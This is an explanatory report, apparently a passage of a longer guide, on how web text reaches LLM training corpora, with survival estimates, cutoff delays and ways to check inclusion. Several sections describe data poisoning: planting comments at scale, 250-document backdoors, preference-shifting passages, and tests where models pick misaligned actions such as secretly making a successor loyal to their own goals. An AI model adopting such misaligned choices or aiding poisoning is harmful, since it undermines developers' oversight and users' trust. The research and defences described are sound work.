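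Reddit's agreements matter more for access. Reddit made deals with Google and OpenAI in 2024, then changed its robots.txt file to disallow crawlers in general. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic for allegedly taking posts without permission. A recent Reddit post may therefore be available to Google and OpenAI but missing from new Common Crawl archives and the open corpora built on them.

Publishers' agreements differ in whether they cover training. The New York Times's May 2025 agreement with Amazon allows Amazon to train its models on Times articles. The Washington Post's April 2025 agreement with OpenAI, as announced, covered summaries, quotations and links in ChatGPT's answers, which is retrieval rather than training. A contributor who hopes to reach a training corpus through a newspaper needs to know which kind of agreement the paper has.

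If an agreement does cover training, the newspaper can block crawlers and still supply its articles directly to the developer. An opinion piece in that newspaper can then reach the developer without being captured by Common Crawl, though an editor must still approve it. The publisher's announcement rarely includes the mixture weight, so outsiders can't tell whether the developer uses the articles once, several times or not at all.

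## Estimating how much published text survives, and how much would matter

Suppose an institute puts 1,000 English essays on its own website and wants to estimate how many will reach a training corpus. It can multiply 1,000 by the chance that an essay survives each stage, as long as it keeps track of which chances are measured and which are guesses.

Zhang and colleagues measured the filtering stage by running 1,904 raw captures from six Common Crawl archives of 2026 through their own reproductions of published pipelines. FineWeb's pipeline kept 8.7% of the captures and DCLM's kept 0.2%. These rates understate an English essay's chances, because only 28.1% of the captures were in English and both pipelines try to exclude other languages. If all the survivors were English, FineWeb's pipeline kept about 31% of the English captures (8.7 ÷ 28.1) and DCLM's kept about 0.7% (0.2 ÷ 28.1).

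| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Essays on the site | 1,000 | Given |
| Share that the crawler captures | 40% | Assumption |
| Share of captured essays that FineWeb keeps | 31% | Measured on English pages of all kinds, assumed to hold for essays |
| Share of captured essays that DCLM keeps | 0.7% | The same, but from only three or four surviving pages |
| Share of surviving essays that training uses | 100% | Assumption |

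The estimate is then about 120 essays for FineWeb (1,000 × 0.4 × 0.31) and about 3 for DCLM (1,000 × 0.4 × 0.007).

The capture rate is the institute's guess. A small-site owner who checked his own pages found 42 of 97 in a single monthly crawl, which is close to 40%. But a crawl captures only about 62 pages from the average domain, and at that rate it would include about 6% of the institute's essays. FineWeb combines many crawls, which gives each essay more chances to be included. Once the essays have been online for a few months, the institute can replace its guess with a count of how many were captured.

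The FineWeb survival rate is far more certain than the DCLM rate. When Zhang and colleagues looked at English pages separately, 33.2% survived FineWeb, which would mean 133 essays. The DCLM rate of 0.2% is based on only three or four surviving pages out of 1,904, so sampling error alone would allow anything from about one essay to about eight. The team also applied DCLM's classifier to the English pages without the steps that normally come before it, and 11.2% passed. If the classifier were the only filter, about 45 essays would pass.

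Essays may do better than these averages, because a sample of raw English pages presumably includes shop listings and near-empty pages. Technical documentation can do much worse. When the researchers tested 2,000 genuine documents from seven open-source software projects, FineWeb's pipeline kept 0.3% of them and DCLM's kept 0.2%, but C4's kept 55.3%.

| Change to the estimate | Essays in FineWeb | Essays in DCLM |
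|---|---|---|
| None | 124 | 3 |
| The crawler captures 6% | 19 | Fewer than 1 |
| The crawler captures 80% | 248 | 6 |
| The essays do no better than technical documentation | 1 | 1 |

If each essay's outcome were independent of the others, the FineWeb total would usually fall between about 100 and 145. But the essays share a server, a page template and probably a style, so they may well be included or left out together. The figure of 120 is therefore best read as an average over many such institutes, and the total for any one institute could be far from it.

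The last assumption is also generous. Olmo 3 was trained on about a third of the web documents in its cleaned pool. If a developer were equally selective with FineWeb, and the institute's essays were typical of the corpus, the developer would train on about 40 of the essays.

### A check against pages that really got in

Zhang and colleagues also tracked text that opponents of AI had deliberately put in front of crawlers. In six monthly crawls from January to June 2026, Common Crawl captured such text 704 times, collecting 564 distinct documents. The captures came from three of the eight addresses that Reddit users had disclosed. A maze made with Nepenthes produced 511 captures and 495 documents. Poison Fountain's feed, which generates new text for every visitor, produced 14 captures and 14 documents. A blogger's home-made trap produced 179 captures but only 55 documents, because it serves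 the same few pages under many addresses.

The tools' developers run all three addresses. The study found no captured output from an independent site that had adopted one of the tools, and the one independent copy of Poison Fountain on the list had no Common Crawl record. The total also leaves out 4,353 documents from two sites belonging to the developer of Iocaine, another crawler trap, because no Reddit post in the study's data had disclosed those sites.

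The team searched FineWeb to see whether any of this text had gone further. The released version ends in mid-2025, and by then Common Crawl contained only one of the three sources, the Nepenthes maze, with 53 pages. The team searched two of the four crawls that contained those pages, covering more than 443 million FineWeb documents, and found one page of the maze. The page's timestamp matched Common Crawl's record to the second.

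This result is a small test of the method behind the institute's estimate. The two crawls held 36 of the maze's pages, and the reproduced FineWeb pipeline kept 3.0% of archived maze pages, so the expected number of survivors was 36 × 0.03, or 1.08. The search found one, which is encouraging, but a single page can't confirm the rate. If the true survival rate were twice as high, the search would still have found one page or none more than a third of the time.

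Unlike the maze's nonsense, Poison Fountain's faulty code files passed the code filters, which check form, almost as often as real ones (93.6% against 95.0%). Among the files checked for defects, the defective share fell only from 66.5% before filtering to 65.2% after. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model on any of this material, so their results don't show how it would affect one.

### Comments on other people's pages

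Unlike the institute, which controls its whole site, a person who comments on someone else's article controls only a few sentences, and their survival depends largely on the rest of the page. Graf and colleagues estimated the chances of survival with a method they call HalfLife. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 archive and found reader comments on 3.4% of them. In stored copies of such pages, they replaced real comments with invented ones averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through the extractor and filters used to build Dolma 3.

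The extractor kept the invented comment 71.9% of the time. Of the pages that remained, 28.8% passed the fixed rules, 40.4% of those passed the English filters, and 47.1% of those scored high enough for their topic. Together the three filters let through 5.5%. The overall estimate is:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13%

(The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.) Of the pages that kept their original comments, 7.2% passed the same filters, and Graf and colleagues concluded that the invented comments made no significant difference to survival. Adverts, the other route they examined, fail earlier because Common Crawl never captures their text.

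At a success rate of 0.13%, getting 250 documents into a corpus would require trying about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting, but their estimate probably overstates how well the method works. They never posted a comment on a live site. They counted a page as open to comments if its stored HTML contained any, but the site might require an account or block automated visitors, or moderators might delete such comments before a crawler arrives. They also sampled only pages that Common Crawl had already captured, and used filters from a single pipeline.

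Site owners and corpus builders can both make it harder to get text into training data through comments. Owners can require accounts, limit how fast visitors post, and flag repetitive comments. A large share of the pages with comments run on WordPress and a few similar platforms, so a change to one platform could protect many sites. Corpus builders could strip comments during extraction, or compare two captures of a page and be more suspicious of newly added comments.

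When a developer has a model rewrite web pages before training, some kinds of planted text survive better than others. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs kept their meaning. A true claim in an institute's essay might survive at a similar rate, though the study didn't test that.

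### Why 250 documents can be enough for a backdoor

If about 120 of the institute's essays do enter a corpus of trillions of tokens, a well-known experiment on backdoors appears to suggest that they could matter despite being such a small share. Backdoors are behaviours planted in a model that appear only when a chosen trigger is present.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Half of the models, including all the largest ones, were trained on about 20 tokens per weight, or about 260 billion tokens for the largest. The rest were smaller models trained on half or double that ratio. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 documents through each model's training text to teach it to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed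 with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250.

For the largest model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. The largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text but was no harder to affect. This may be because larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution. In a smaller experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, the number of planted documents again mattered much more than their share of the text.

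Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switch backdoor. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive post-training, but they cite earlier work by Yiming Zhang and others in which the gibberish backdoor survived it, though the models had no more than 7 billion weights.

Changing the views a model expresses is different from planting a backdoor. A backdoor's trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else in the corpus, so almost no other document trains the model to respond to it differently. Text meant to change a model's view of nuclear power, for example, competes with everything else the corpus contains on the subject. The new view also has to show up when users ask about the subject in their own words, not just in response to one phrase. The closest honest equivalent to a trigger is probably a new term that appears only in the institute's essays.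 A few hundred documents might train a model to explain the term without leading it to adopt the institute's views.

### Changing a preference

The training runs by Graf and colleagues, in which planted passages made small models favour one company or product over a rival, come closer to persuasion. For each of three rivalries, they trained models on 40 short passages and tested them on 20 others that gave different reasons for the same preference. For models with 1.3 billion weights, the shift towards the favoured name was:

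| Planted share of training tokens | Shift after pretraining | Shift after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 11.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 0.01% | 18.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 0.1% | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

Instruction tuning, in which a model learns from example conversations, removed most of the effect at every dose. Afterward, the effect was nearly the same across doses, although the largest dose was a hundred times the smallest. Each figure comes from only 60 test items, so the gaps of about a point in the last column mean little.

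Smaller models kept more of the preference. At the highest dose, the smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points, or about 40%, while the largest kept about 14%. If the trend continued, the effect might be negligible in commercial models, which are far larger and go through much more post-training. The team didn't test that, and the trend isn't perfectly smooth. The team measured which of two answers a model rated as more likely, and the model's advice to a user might differ.

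The results allow a rough comparison between share and quantity. The smallest model trained on about 2.6 billion tokens, so a dose of 0.01% gave it about 260,000 planted tokens, which shifted its preference by 9.5 points before tuning. A model with 709 million weights got a similar quantity, about 284,000 tokens, at the lowest dose of 0.001%, and its preference shifted by 11.1 points. The effect was no weaker at a tenth of the share, so the amount of text may matter more than its share for preferences too. Other pairs of results fit this pattern less well, and the experiment wasn't designed to test it.

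If an average essay has 1,500 words, or about 2,000 tokens, the institute's 120 essays come to 240,000 tokens, nearly as many as the 284,000 planted in the experiment. But the planted tokens consisted of the same 40 passages, each repeated well over a hundred times and all arguing for one conclusion. The essays cover many subjects, and any one claim might appear in only a handful of them. FineWeb is also more than 500 times as large as the 709-million-weight model's training text, so the essays would be diluted far more than the planted text was in the experiment.

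### What models learn from writing about AI

Some people who write for future models hope to influence how those models behave, and others worry that essays about dangerous AI could teach models to be dangerous. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training text about AI affects a model's behavior. They trained models of 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each, mostly from DCLM, and varied what the training text contained about AI.

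The test had 4,174 invented situations, each with two possible actions. One was aligned, meaning it fitted what the AI's developers intended. The other was misaligned but tempting, such as secretly making a successor loyal to the AI's own goals. A model choosing at random would take the misaligned action half the time.

For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers had language models write thousands of documents about AI systems in similar situations, including research papers, news articles and film summaries. They wrote none for the remaining 1,503, which tested whether any change carried over to new situations. Before post-training, the models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

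| Text about AI in the training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 45% to 31% is the most relevant result for people who publish on the web, because it measures the effect of text already published. Existing writing about AI seems to have influenced the model. But the filter removed everything that matched a broad list of terms, about 46 billion tokens in the main pretraining stage, so we can infer little from the result about any one author's influence. The result also doesn't isolate the effect of gloomy texts, since Tice and colleagues note that the filtered model was trained on hardly any discussion of AI in high-stakes situations, good or bad.

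The extra documents made up about 1% of the training tokens, or about 5 billion tokens in the main stage. That is equivalent to 2.5 million essays of 2,000 tokens each, and on average about 2,800 documents matched each question. An institute with 120 surviving essays would contribute far less text, so the experiment is better evidence of what a developer could do by deliberately adding text than of what the institute could do by publishing it.

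Post-training reduced the differences but did not eliminate them. When the team gave the models no instructions about how an assistant should behave, the model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 35% of the time, and the one trained with extra documents about aligned AI chose it 13% of the time. The model trained with extra documents about misaligned AI chose it 27% of the time, less often than the model trained on ordinary web text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

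That result changed when documents about misaligned AI entered only in midtraining or in a short stage after it. The finished models then chose the misaligned action about 45% of the time, ten percentage points more often than the ordinary model. These late additions used about 500 million tokens, a tenth as many as the full-length version. Late documents about aligned AI cut the rate before post-training to between 1% and 6%. But ordinary web pages, even high-scoring ones, seldom reach this part of training.

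The team found that stories with kind AI characters, including public-domain novels rewritten to give the hero an AI companion, performed far worse than documents describing how an AI behaves in a particular situation. Much of a story's text is plot and scenery, and most of these stories had nothing to do with the dangerous choices in the test. Some of the text in the midtraining experiments came from Hyperstition, a group that had curated hundreds of thousands of stories about aligned AI. When a developer or research team accepts a writer's work directly, the text doesn't need to reach a crawler or pass the filters for web pages.

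The finding has important limits. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, and they tested the models by having them choose between two written answers, which doesn't show what a model would do with real tools and a long task. Their post-training also left out methods that large developers now use, including training on written principles. The change was fairly narrow. Scores on a standard set of personality traits hardly moved, and the extra documents didn't prevent a model from becoming broadly misaligned after later training on narrowly harmful examples. The aligned documents also lowered average scores on seven ability tests by two to four percentage points.

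At least one large developer takes the hypothesis seriously. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* follows up on work by Tice and colleagues and raises the possibility that AI agents form expectations about their own behaviour from published discussions of AI risk and depictions of humans losing control.

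## How long it takes for a text to reach a released model

Suppose the beekeeper publishes her article on 2 February 2026. Before it can affect a released model's weights, a crawler has to capture the page, Common Crawl has to release that month's archive, and a developer has to add the archive to a corpus before freezing the corpus, or closing it to additions. The developer then has to pretrain the model, train it further, test it and release it. Some of these steps overlap, and developers give dates for only a few, but the public dates are enough for a rough estimate.

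### The parts of the delay

The wait for a crawl to capture the page varies most. If the page has a 5% chance of capture in each monthly crawl and the months are independent, it takes 14 crawls to have an even chance of being captured at least once. A typical page on the small site that had 42 of its 97 pages in one crawl would have about a two-in-three chance after two crawls. Releasing the archive adds perhaps another month.

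Developers don't always use the newest data. The Allen Institute released Olmo 3 in November 2025, but the copy of Wikipedia in its training data was from March 2023. That copy didn't include an edit made in April 2023, 31 months before the release. The edit could still have reached the model if another site copied it and a later web crawl collected that site's version.

The European Union requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The research group AIAL surveyed these summaries in *GPAI Training Transparency* and found that 80 are public and 46 models still lack one. AIAL gives the summaries for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 a D+ for usefulness, but both include dates.

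OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives a crawling period that ends in about May 2026 and a date of no later than 6 August for the latest data of any kind. The model went on sale in the EU on 3 September, so training on the newest crawled pages and the testing that followed took about four months at most. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives a crawling period that runs into July 2026, the month of release. Neither company dates the pretraining run or explains what its latest data was. OpenAI's data from June onwards presumably came from sources other than its crawler, such as users' conversations or machine-written text. The pages that Anthropic crawled in July may not have been used in pretraining.

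A text that just misses a corpus has to wait for the next one. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, two pages of technical documentation, the knowledge cutoffs of these models are 1 December 2025 and 30 April 2026, five months apart. For the beekeeper's article, a quick route and a slow one might look like this:

| Part of the delay | Quick | Slow | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
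| Waiting for a capture | 1 month | 14 months | First crawl, or an even chance at 5% a month |
| Release of the crawl | 1 month | 1 month | Assumption |
| Waiting for the developer to freeze the corpus | 1 month | 5 months | Assumption, or the time between OpenAI's two cutoffs |
| Pretraining, later training, testing and release | 4 months | 11 months | GPT-6 Astra, or GPT-5 |
| Total | 7 months | 31 months | |

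The quick route ends with the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the slow route ends in September 2028. Both dates apply only if the article passes every filter. OpenAI says it used Common Crawl but doesn't say which archives, so even an article captured in February 2026 may not be in GPT-6 Astra's training data.

### Stated cutoffs and release dates

Developers' stated cutoffs give a rough idea of the last part of the delay, between cutoff and release. The gaps below are measured from month to month, or from day to day where the developer gives exact dates.

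| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | August 2024 | April 2025 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | March 2025 | May 2025 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | January 2025 | June 2025 | 5 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | September 2024 | August 2025 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | January 2025 | November 2025 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | August 2025 | November 2025 | 3 |
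| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | August 2025 | February 2026 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 1 December 2025 | 23 April 2026 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | January 2026 | June 2026 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) | March 2026 | July 2026 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | May 2026 | July 2026 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | March 2026, January 2025 in some domains | August 2026 | 5 or 19 |
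| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | September 2026 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | March 2026, January 2025 in some domains | September 2026 | 6 or 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | September 2026 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | October 2026 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | October 2026 or later | 4 or more |

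Most of these cutoffs come from the developers. Anthropic gives its cutoffs in *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, *Models overview* and pages on single models, such as *Claude Fable 5*. The cutoff for Claude Opus 5, however, comes from a newsletter article, *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. The release months for the newest Gemini models are the dates of their entries in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, so they could be slightly off.

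Half of the 2025 releases in the table came out more than six months after their stated cutoffs. Using the later of Google's two dates, most of the 2026 releases came out two to six months after theirs. It is uncertain whether the gap is really shrinking, because the table covers only some of the models released in these two years and the companies don't all define a cutoff the same way.

A newer model isn't always trained on newer text. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 share a cutoff of August 2025, and all the current Claude models in the table share a cutoff of June 2026. A text that Common Crawl first captured in September 2025 was probably too late for both Opus models, even though Opus 4.6 came out five months later.

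### Why the stated cutoff misleads

Anthropic publishes two dates for each recent model, a "reliable knowledge cutoff" and a "training data cutoff". The dates can differ because a model may have trained on a little text from months that it knows poorly. For Claude Fable 5.1, both are June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described March 2025 as the date up to which the model's knowledge was most extensive and reliable, which doesn't rule out training on some later text.

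Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) gives a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that the model's knowledge of some domains may stop at January 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* repeats the warning. The 3.7 Flash card doesn't list the domains, so someone who published an article in mid-2025 can't tell from the card whether it came out before the cutoff for its subject.

Asking a model for its cutoff is even less reliable. In *Stealth Model Swap?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users found that GPT-5.5 gave its cutoff as June 2024, about a year and a half before the documented date. One reply suggested that the model's answer might be outdated, that requests might be going to a different model, or that the documentation might be wrong. Because a model has no direct access to the dates of its training files, it has to infer its cutoff from its training text or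 repeat what its developers trained it to give. Much of the text about AI models in its corpus describes earlier ones.

### The first measurement of effective cutoffs

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to measure how recent a model's knowledge of a particular source is. The result, called the effective cutoff, is the date of the version of the source that the model fits best. The method doesn't require access to the training data.

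The team took about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles and collected a monthly version of each from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so it is usually lower for text the model has trained on. For each month, they discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of values and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average is the effective cutoff. The low point is sometimes broad, so the team advises reading it as a range of dates.

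To check the method, they searched almost 4 trillion tokens of open training data for copies of the same articles and matched each copy to the closest monthly version. The results for three groups of models were very different:

| Models | Newest relevant training data | Effective cutoff for Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J | Wikipedia copy from March 2020 | March 2020 |
| FalconRW | Common Crawl up to February 2023, excluding Wikipedia's own site | About January 2020 |
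| RedPajama | Wikipedia copy from March 2023 | Mid-2019 |

RedPajama's effective cutoff was almost four years earlier than the date of its Wikipedia copy. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in its training data were versions from before 2023.

Cheng and colleagues found two causes, one of which is that new crawls contain old text. A Common Crawl archive from 2023 includes many old versions of Wikipedia articles, some from as far back as 2016, because other sites copied them and never updated the copies. FalconRW's developers excluded Wikipedia's own site from the training data, but the model still learned old versions of Wikipedia articles from these other sites.

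The other cause is that duplicate removal misses many copies. The team found documents in C4 that differed only in spacing, and others elsewhere that differed only in citation numbers. RedPajama even contained exact duplicates. Each surviving copy of an old version trains the model further to predict the old wording, while the official Wikipedia copy usually contains each article once.

Pythia shows how weighting can prevent this. Its developers trained it on three copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia and relatively little web text, and its perplexity dropped sharply at exactly that month. In a version trained on deduplicated data, the sharp drop disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier.

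A revised text competes with old copies of itself, while a new text has no earlier versions to compete with. If the beekeeper corrects a dose in an article from 2019, a model could still learn the wrong dose from old copies in a corpus built in 2026. The team also tested 500 New York Times articles for each month from January 2016 to July 2020. Newspapers seldom rewrite such articles, and perplexity on them began to rise in early 2020, just when the models' Common Crawl data ended. The date of the last crawl is therefore probably the better guide for new texts.

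Olmo 3's method partly protects revisions because it keeps the most recently crawled version in each group of near-duplicates. This doesn't help if a new crawl picks up an old copy on another site, or if the article has changed so much that the software no longer matches the two versions.

The effective cutoff is also an average over a source, so a model that best fits the 2019 wording of most Wikipedia articles may still reproduce many facts from 2022. The articles in the test were among the most edited on Wikipedia and probably among the most copied, so old versions should be a smaller problem for most websites.

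### What later tests found

Later researchers have mostly tested models on facts about events, which users care about more than an article's wording. *TiEBe* (2025) tests models with questions about notable events around the world. Accuracy dropped for events from 2023 to 2025, and most models refused more questions about them. This period includes months on both sides of the models' cutoffs, so the drop doesn't measure how well the models could answer questions about the final months of their training data. Sabiá-3, one of the models tested, also refused unusually many questions about events well before its cutoff, so a refusal is poor evidence that a text was missing from training.

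*LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark for finding the real cutoff dates of a model's training data, notes that the release date is a firm upper limit on how recent that data can be only for models whose weights anyone can download. A company that offers a model only through its own service can change it after release.

Two newer benchmarks measure knowledge fact by fact. *FutureBench* (2026) has 1,827 questions about events between January 2020 and April 2024, before the reported cutoffs of the models tested on them, and 1,802 about events from November 2024 to April 2026. It first asks each question without supporting text to see which ones a model can answer, instead of assuming that models know everything in the first group. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) compares how often models answer questions about dated facts correctly with how often they claim to know such facts.

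### Thin coverage just before a cutoff

Even if a developer includes every Common Crawl archive up to the cutoff, pages published in the last few months will be thinly covered. At a 5% chance of capture per month, a page published 24 months before the last crawl has a 71% chance of being in at least one archive, while one published just before the last crawl has a 5% chance. In corpora like FineWeb, which keep a copy from each archive, older pages have also had more time to accumulate copies.

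People also keep writing about events long after they happen. If a bridge collapses a week before the cutoff, the corpus may contain a handful of early news reports, whereas for a collapse two years earlier it may also contain the official inquiry's findings and a long Wikipedia article. A model can therefore seem to have an earlier cutoff than it does, especially when asked about minor events.

### Fresh data late in training, and retrieval

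Developers can shorten the delay by adding newer text near the end of training. Olmo 3's academic PDFs stop at December 2024, eleven months before the model's release, but the crawl of hand-picked sites for midtraining ran until June 2025, five months before release.

Gemini 3.7 Flash may be another example. Google built it on Gemini 3.6 Flash but doesn't explain how it updated the model. The two cutoffs would make sense if Google had added newer text on selected subjects to a model whose other training data ends in January 2025. In that case, an article on one of those subjects could reach a model within months, while an article on another subject wouldn't reach one until Google pretrained a new model.

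*LLMLagBench* gives one reason such updates have been rare for large models. Further training on new text can damage what a model already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The gaps of two or three months for several Claude models suggest that Anthropic either has found a way to add recent text late or trains and tests very quickly, but the published dates don't show which.

Models that can search the web, such as GPT-6 Astra, can use a text without this delay, but only if they identify that a question needs a search. According to *LLMLagBench*, models with search may fail to detect that the answer has changed over time, or may find only part of the information they need. The user then gets an answer that still depends on the older text the model was trained on.

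### When a campaign's effect could first appear

Anyone judging a seeding campaign should first compare its start date with the cutoffs of the models tested. If a campaign put all its pages online on 1 March 2025, that would be five months before GPT-5 came out and eight months before Gemini 3 Pro, but after their stated cutoffs of September 2024 and January 2025. Finding no trace of the campaign in either model would therefore be almost no evidence about whether it worked. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) had the same problem when it studied the Pravda network using a model with a December 2023 cutoff.

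Claude Opus 4.5, which has a cutoff of August 2025, is the first model in the table that could clearly show an effect. By then, Common Crawl would have made only six monthly crawls since the campaign began. At a 5% chance of capture per month, it would have captured about 26% of the pages, and filtering would have removed many of those. A null result on Opus 4.5 would be evidence against a large, immediate effect through Common Crawl, but not against a smaller or later one. Repeating the test on Opus 4.6 would add little, since the two models have the same cutoff and may have been trained on much the same text.

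Models from before a campaign are still useful for comparison. If GPT-5, with web search off, repeated a claim as often as models trained after March 2025, the campaign would probably not be the reason. The claim may already have been on the web.

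## How to check whether a text got in

If the beekeeper asks a chatbot about her article and gets nothing useful, the crawler may have missed the page, a filter may have removed it, or the model may have trained on it once and retained nothing. It makes sense to check stored copies of the web before asking the model, because only the stored copies can distinguish these possibilities.

### Look up the address and read the stored page

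Common Crawl publishes an index of the addresses in each monthly archive, with a lookup server for single addresses and a large table for wider searches. Hugging Face's *The April 2026 web, by the numbers* describes the April table, which has about 2.19 billion rows, one for each crawled page. A row includes the address, the time of the visit, the server's status code and the page's exact location in the archive. Anyone can query the table without downloading it, and counting something across the whole crawl costs a few cents.

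The beekeeper should search for her whole domain, because the crawler may have stored her article under an address with tracking codes attached. She should also try several months, since a page that rarely changes may be missing from most of them. If she finds a record, she needs to open the stored copy and look for a sentence from the middle of the article. A status code of 200 means only that the server reported no error, so the copy could still be a login form or a blank page.

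Zhang and colleagues traced eight disclosed sources of machine-generated text, picked from 173 candidate addresses. They downloaded every archived page from these sources and counted only pages whose content they had checked. The archive held only ordinary blog pages from one source, so counting domain names would have produced a false positive. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* similarly reports that many sites in Glassbridge, a network run by Chinese public relations firms, are in the index, but the stored pages that DFRLab opened contained no article text.

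A readable copy proves that Common Crawl captured the text, but not that the text survived later filtering. If there is no copy, the site's server log may still show a visit from a developer's own crawler. A visit logged as "GPTBot" is convincing only if its network address is on OpenAI's published list, because other bots can use the name.

### Search the released corpora

A few developers release their corpora, but a file of many terabytes is hard to search. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025), a blog post by one of infini-gram's developers, notes that Hugging Face's search function doesn't work on datasets of this size. *Infini-gram* (2024) introduced a search engine that works on them. It sorts every position in a corpus alphabetically by the text that follows, so it can find a phrase without reading the whole corpus.

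That index takes up several times as much space as the text. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, used a compressed index only 44% as large as the text, which made it practical to cover entire Common Crawl archives. According to infini-gram's *API Endpoint* and infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint*, the documentation for the two tools, they cover these corpora:

| Corpus | Documents | infini-gram | infini-gram mini |
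|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, January to July 2025 | 2.4 to 3.0 billion in each of seven crawls | No | Yes |
| Training data of OLMo 2 | 3.2 billion | Yes | No |
| Dolma 1.7 | 3.4 billion | Yes | No |
| DCLM | 2.9 billion | Yes | Yes |
| RedPajama | 931 million | Yes | No |
| C4 | 365 million | Yes | No |
| The Pile | 211 million | Yes | Yes |

A match in a Common Crawl archive shows that the crawler captured the text and that the text survived extraction. A match in DCLM shows that the text also passed DCLM's filters. Only a match in a particular model's training data, such as OLMo 2's, shows that the text was available to that model.

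The best search phrase is a sentence of ten or more words that nobody else is likely to have written. It should contain no apostrophes, accents or links, because extraction may change them. Searches in infini-gram mini are case-sensitive, and infini-gram finds only matches that begin and end where a token does, so a phrase cut off mid-word may fail. Searching for sentences from several parts of the article helps in case duplicate removal deleted one passage. A match may be another site's quotation of the article, so the next step is to open the document that contains it.

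Xu and colleagues also have a measure for whole texts, which they use to find exam questions in web crawls. They take a 50-character window from the start of each word and calculate:

overlap = windows found in the corpus ÷ windows checked

They call a text clean if the overlap is below 20%, suspicious from 20% to 80%, and dirty at 80% or more. The beekeeper's 1,200-word article has about 1,190 such windows. If the corpus contains only a quarter of the article, quoted by another blogger, the overlap will be about 25%. If it contains the whole article, the overlap should be close to 100%, with any shortfall due to text the extractor garbled.

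Neither tool lists FineWeb or Dolma 3. Zhang and colleagues had to scan FineWeb's files directly to find their one page from the Nepenthes maze. For Olmo 3, there is OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), which takes a model's answer, finds passages in it that occur word for word in the training data, and shows the documents containing them. The Allen Institute launched it for its OLMo 2 models (Liu, 2025, *Going beyond open data*). According to the institute's announcement of Olmo 3, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the new models support it too.

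Because OLMoTrace starts from an answer, the beekeeper would first have to get the model to write something close to her own sentence. A match also doesn't prove that her page led to the answer. Influence functions estimate how much a single training document affected a particular response. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes researchers who used them to look for the sources of a model's social reasoning. This method requires access to both the model and its training data.

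### Ask a base model to continue the text

A base model has had no post-training, so it continues whatever text it gets. In a completion test, an auditor gives the model the opening of an article, has it choose the most likely token at every step, and compares the result with the original. DFRLab ran this test on Llama 3.1 405B Base, which reproduced most of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT.

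A model is very unlikely to produce a long, unusual passage word for word by chance, but it may have learned the passage from somewhere other than the page in question. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model, gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document, and collected the cases in which it produced the next 25 exactly. They then deleted every exact occurrence of those 50-token sequences from the data and pretrained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the sequences.

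Near-copies explained many of these cases, because the deletion had missed versions with one changed word. Others came from shorter fragments scattered across the data, or from patterns that a model can continue without having seen them, such as counting. When the team also deleted approximate matches, only about 1% of the completions remained. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with a small OLMo 2 model and found that many of the memorized sequences were licences and other standard text.

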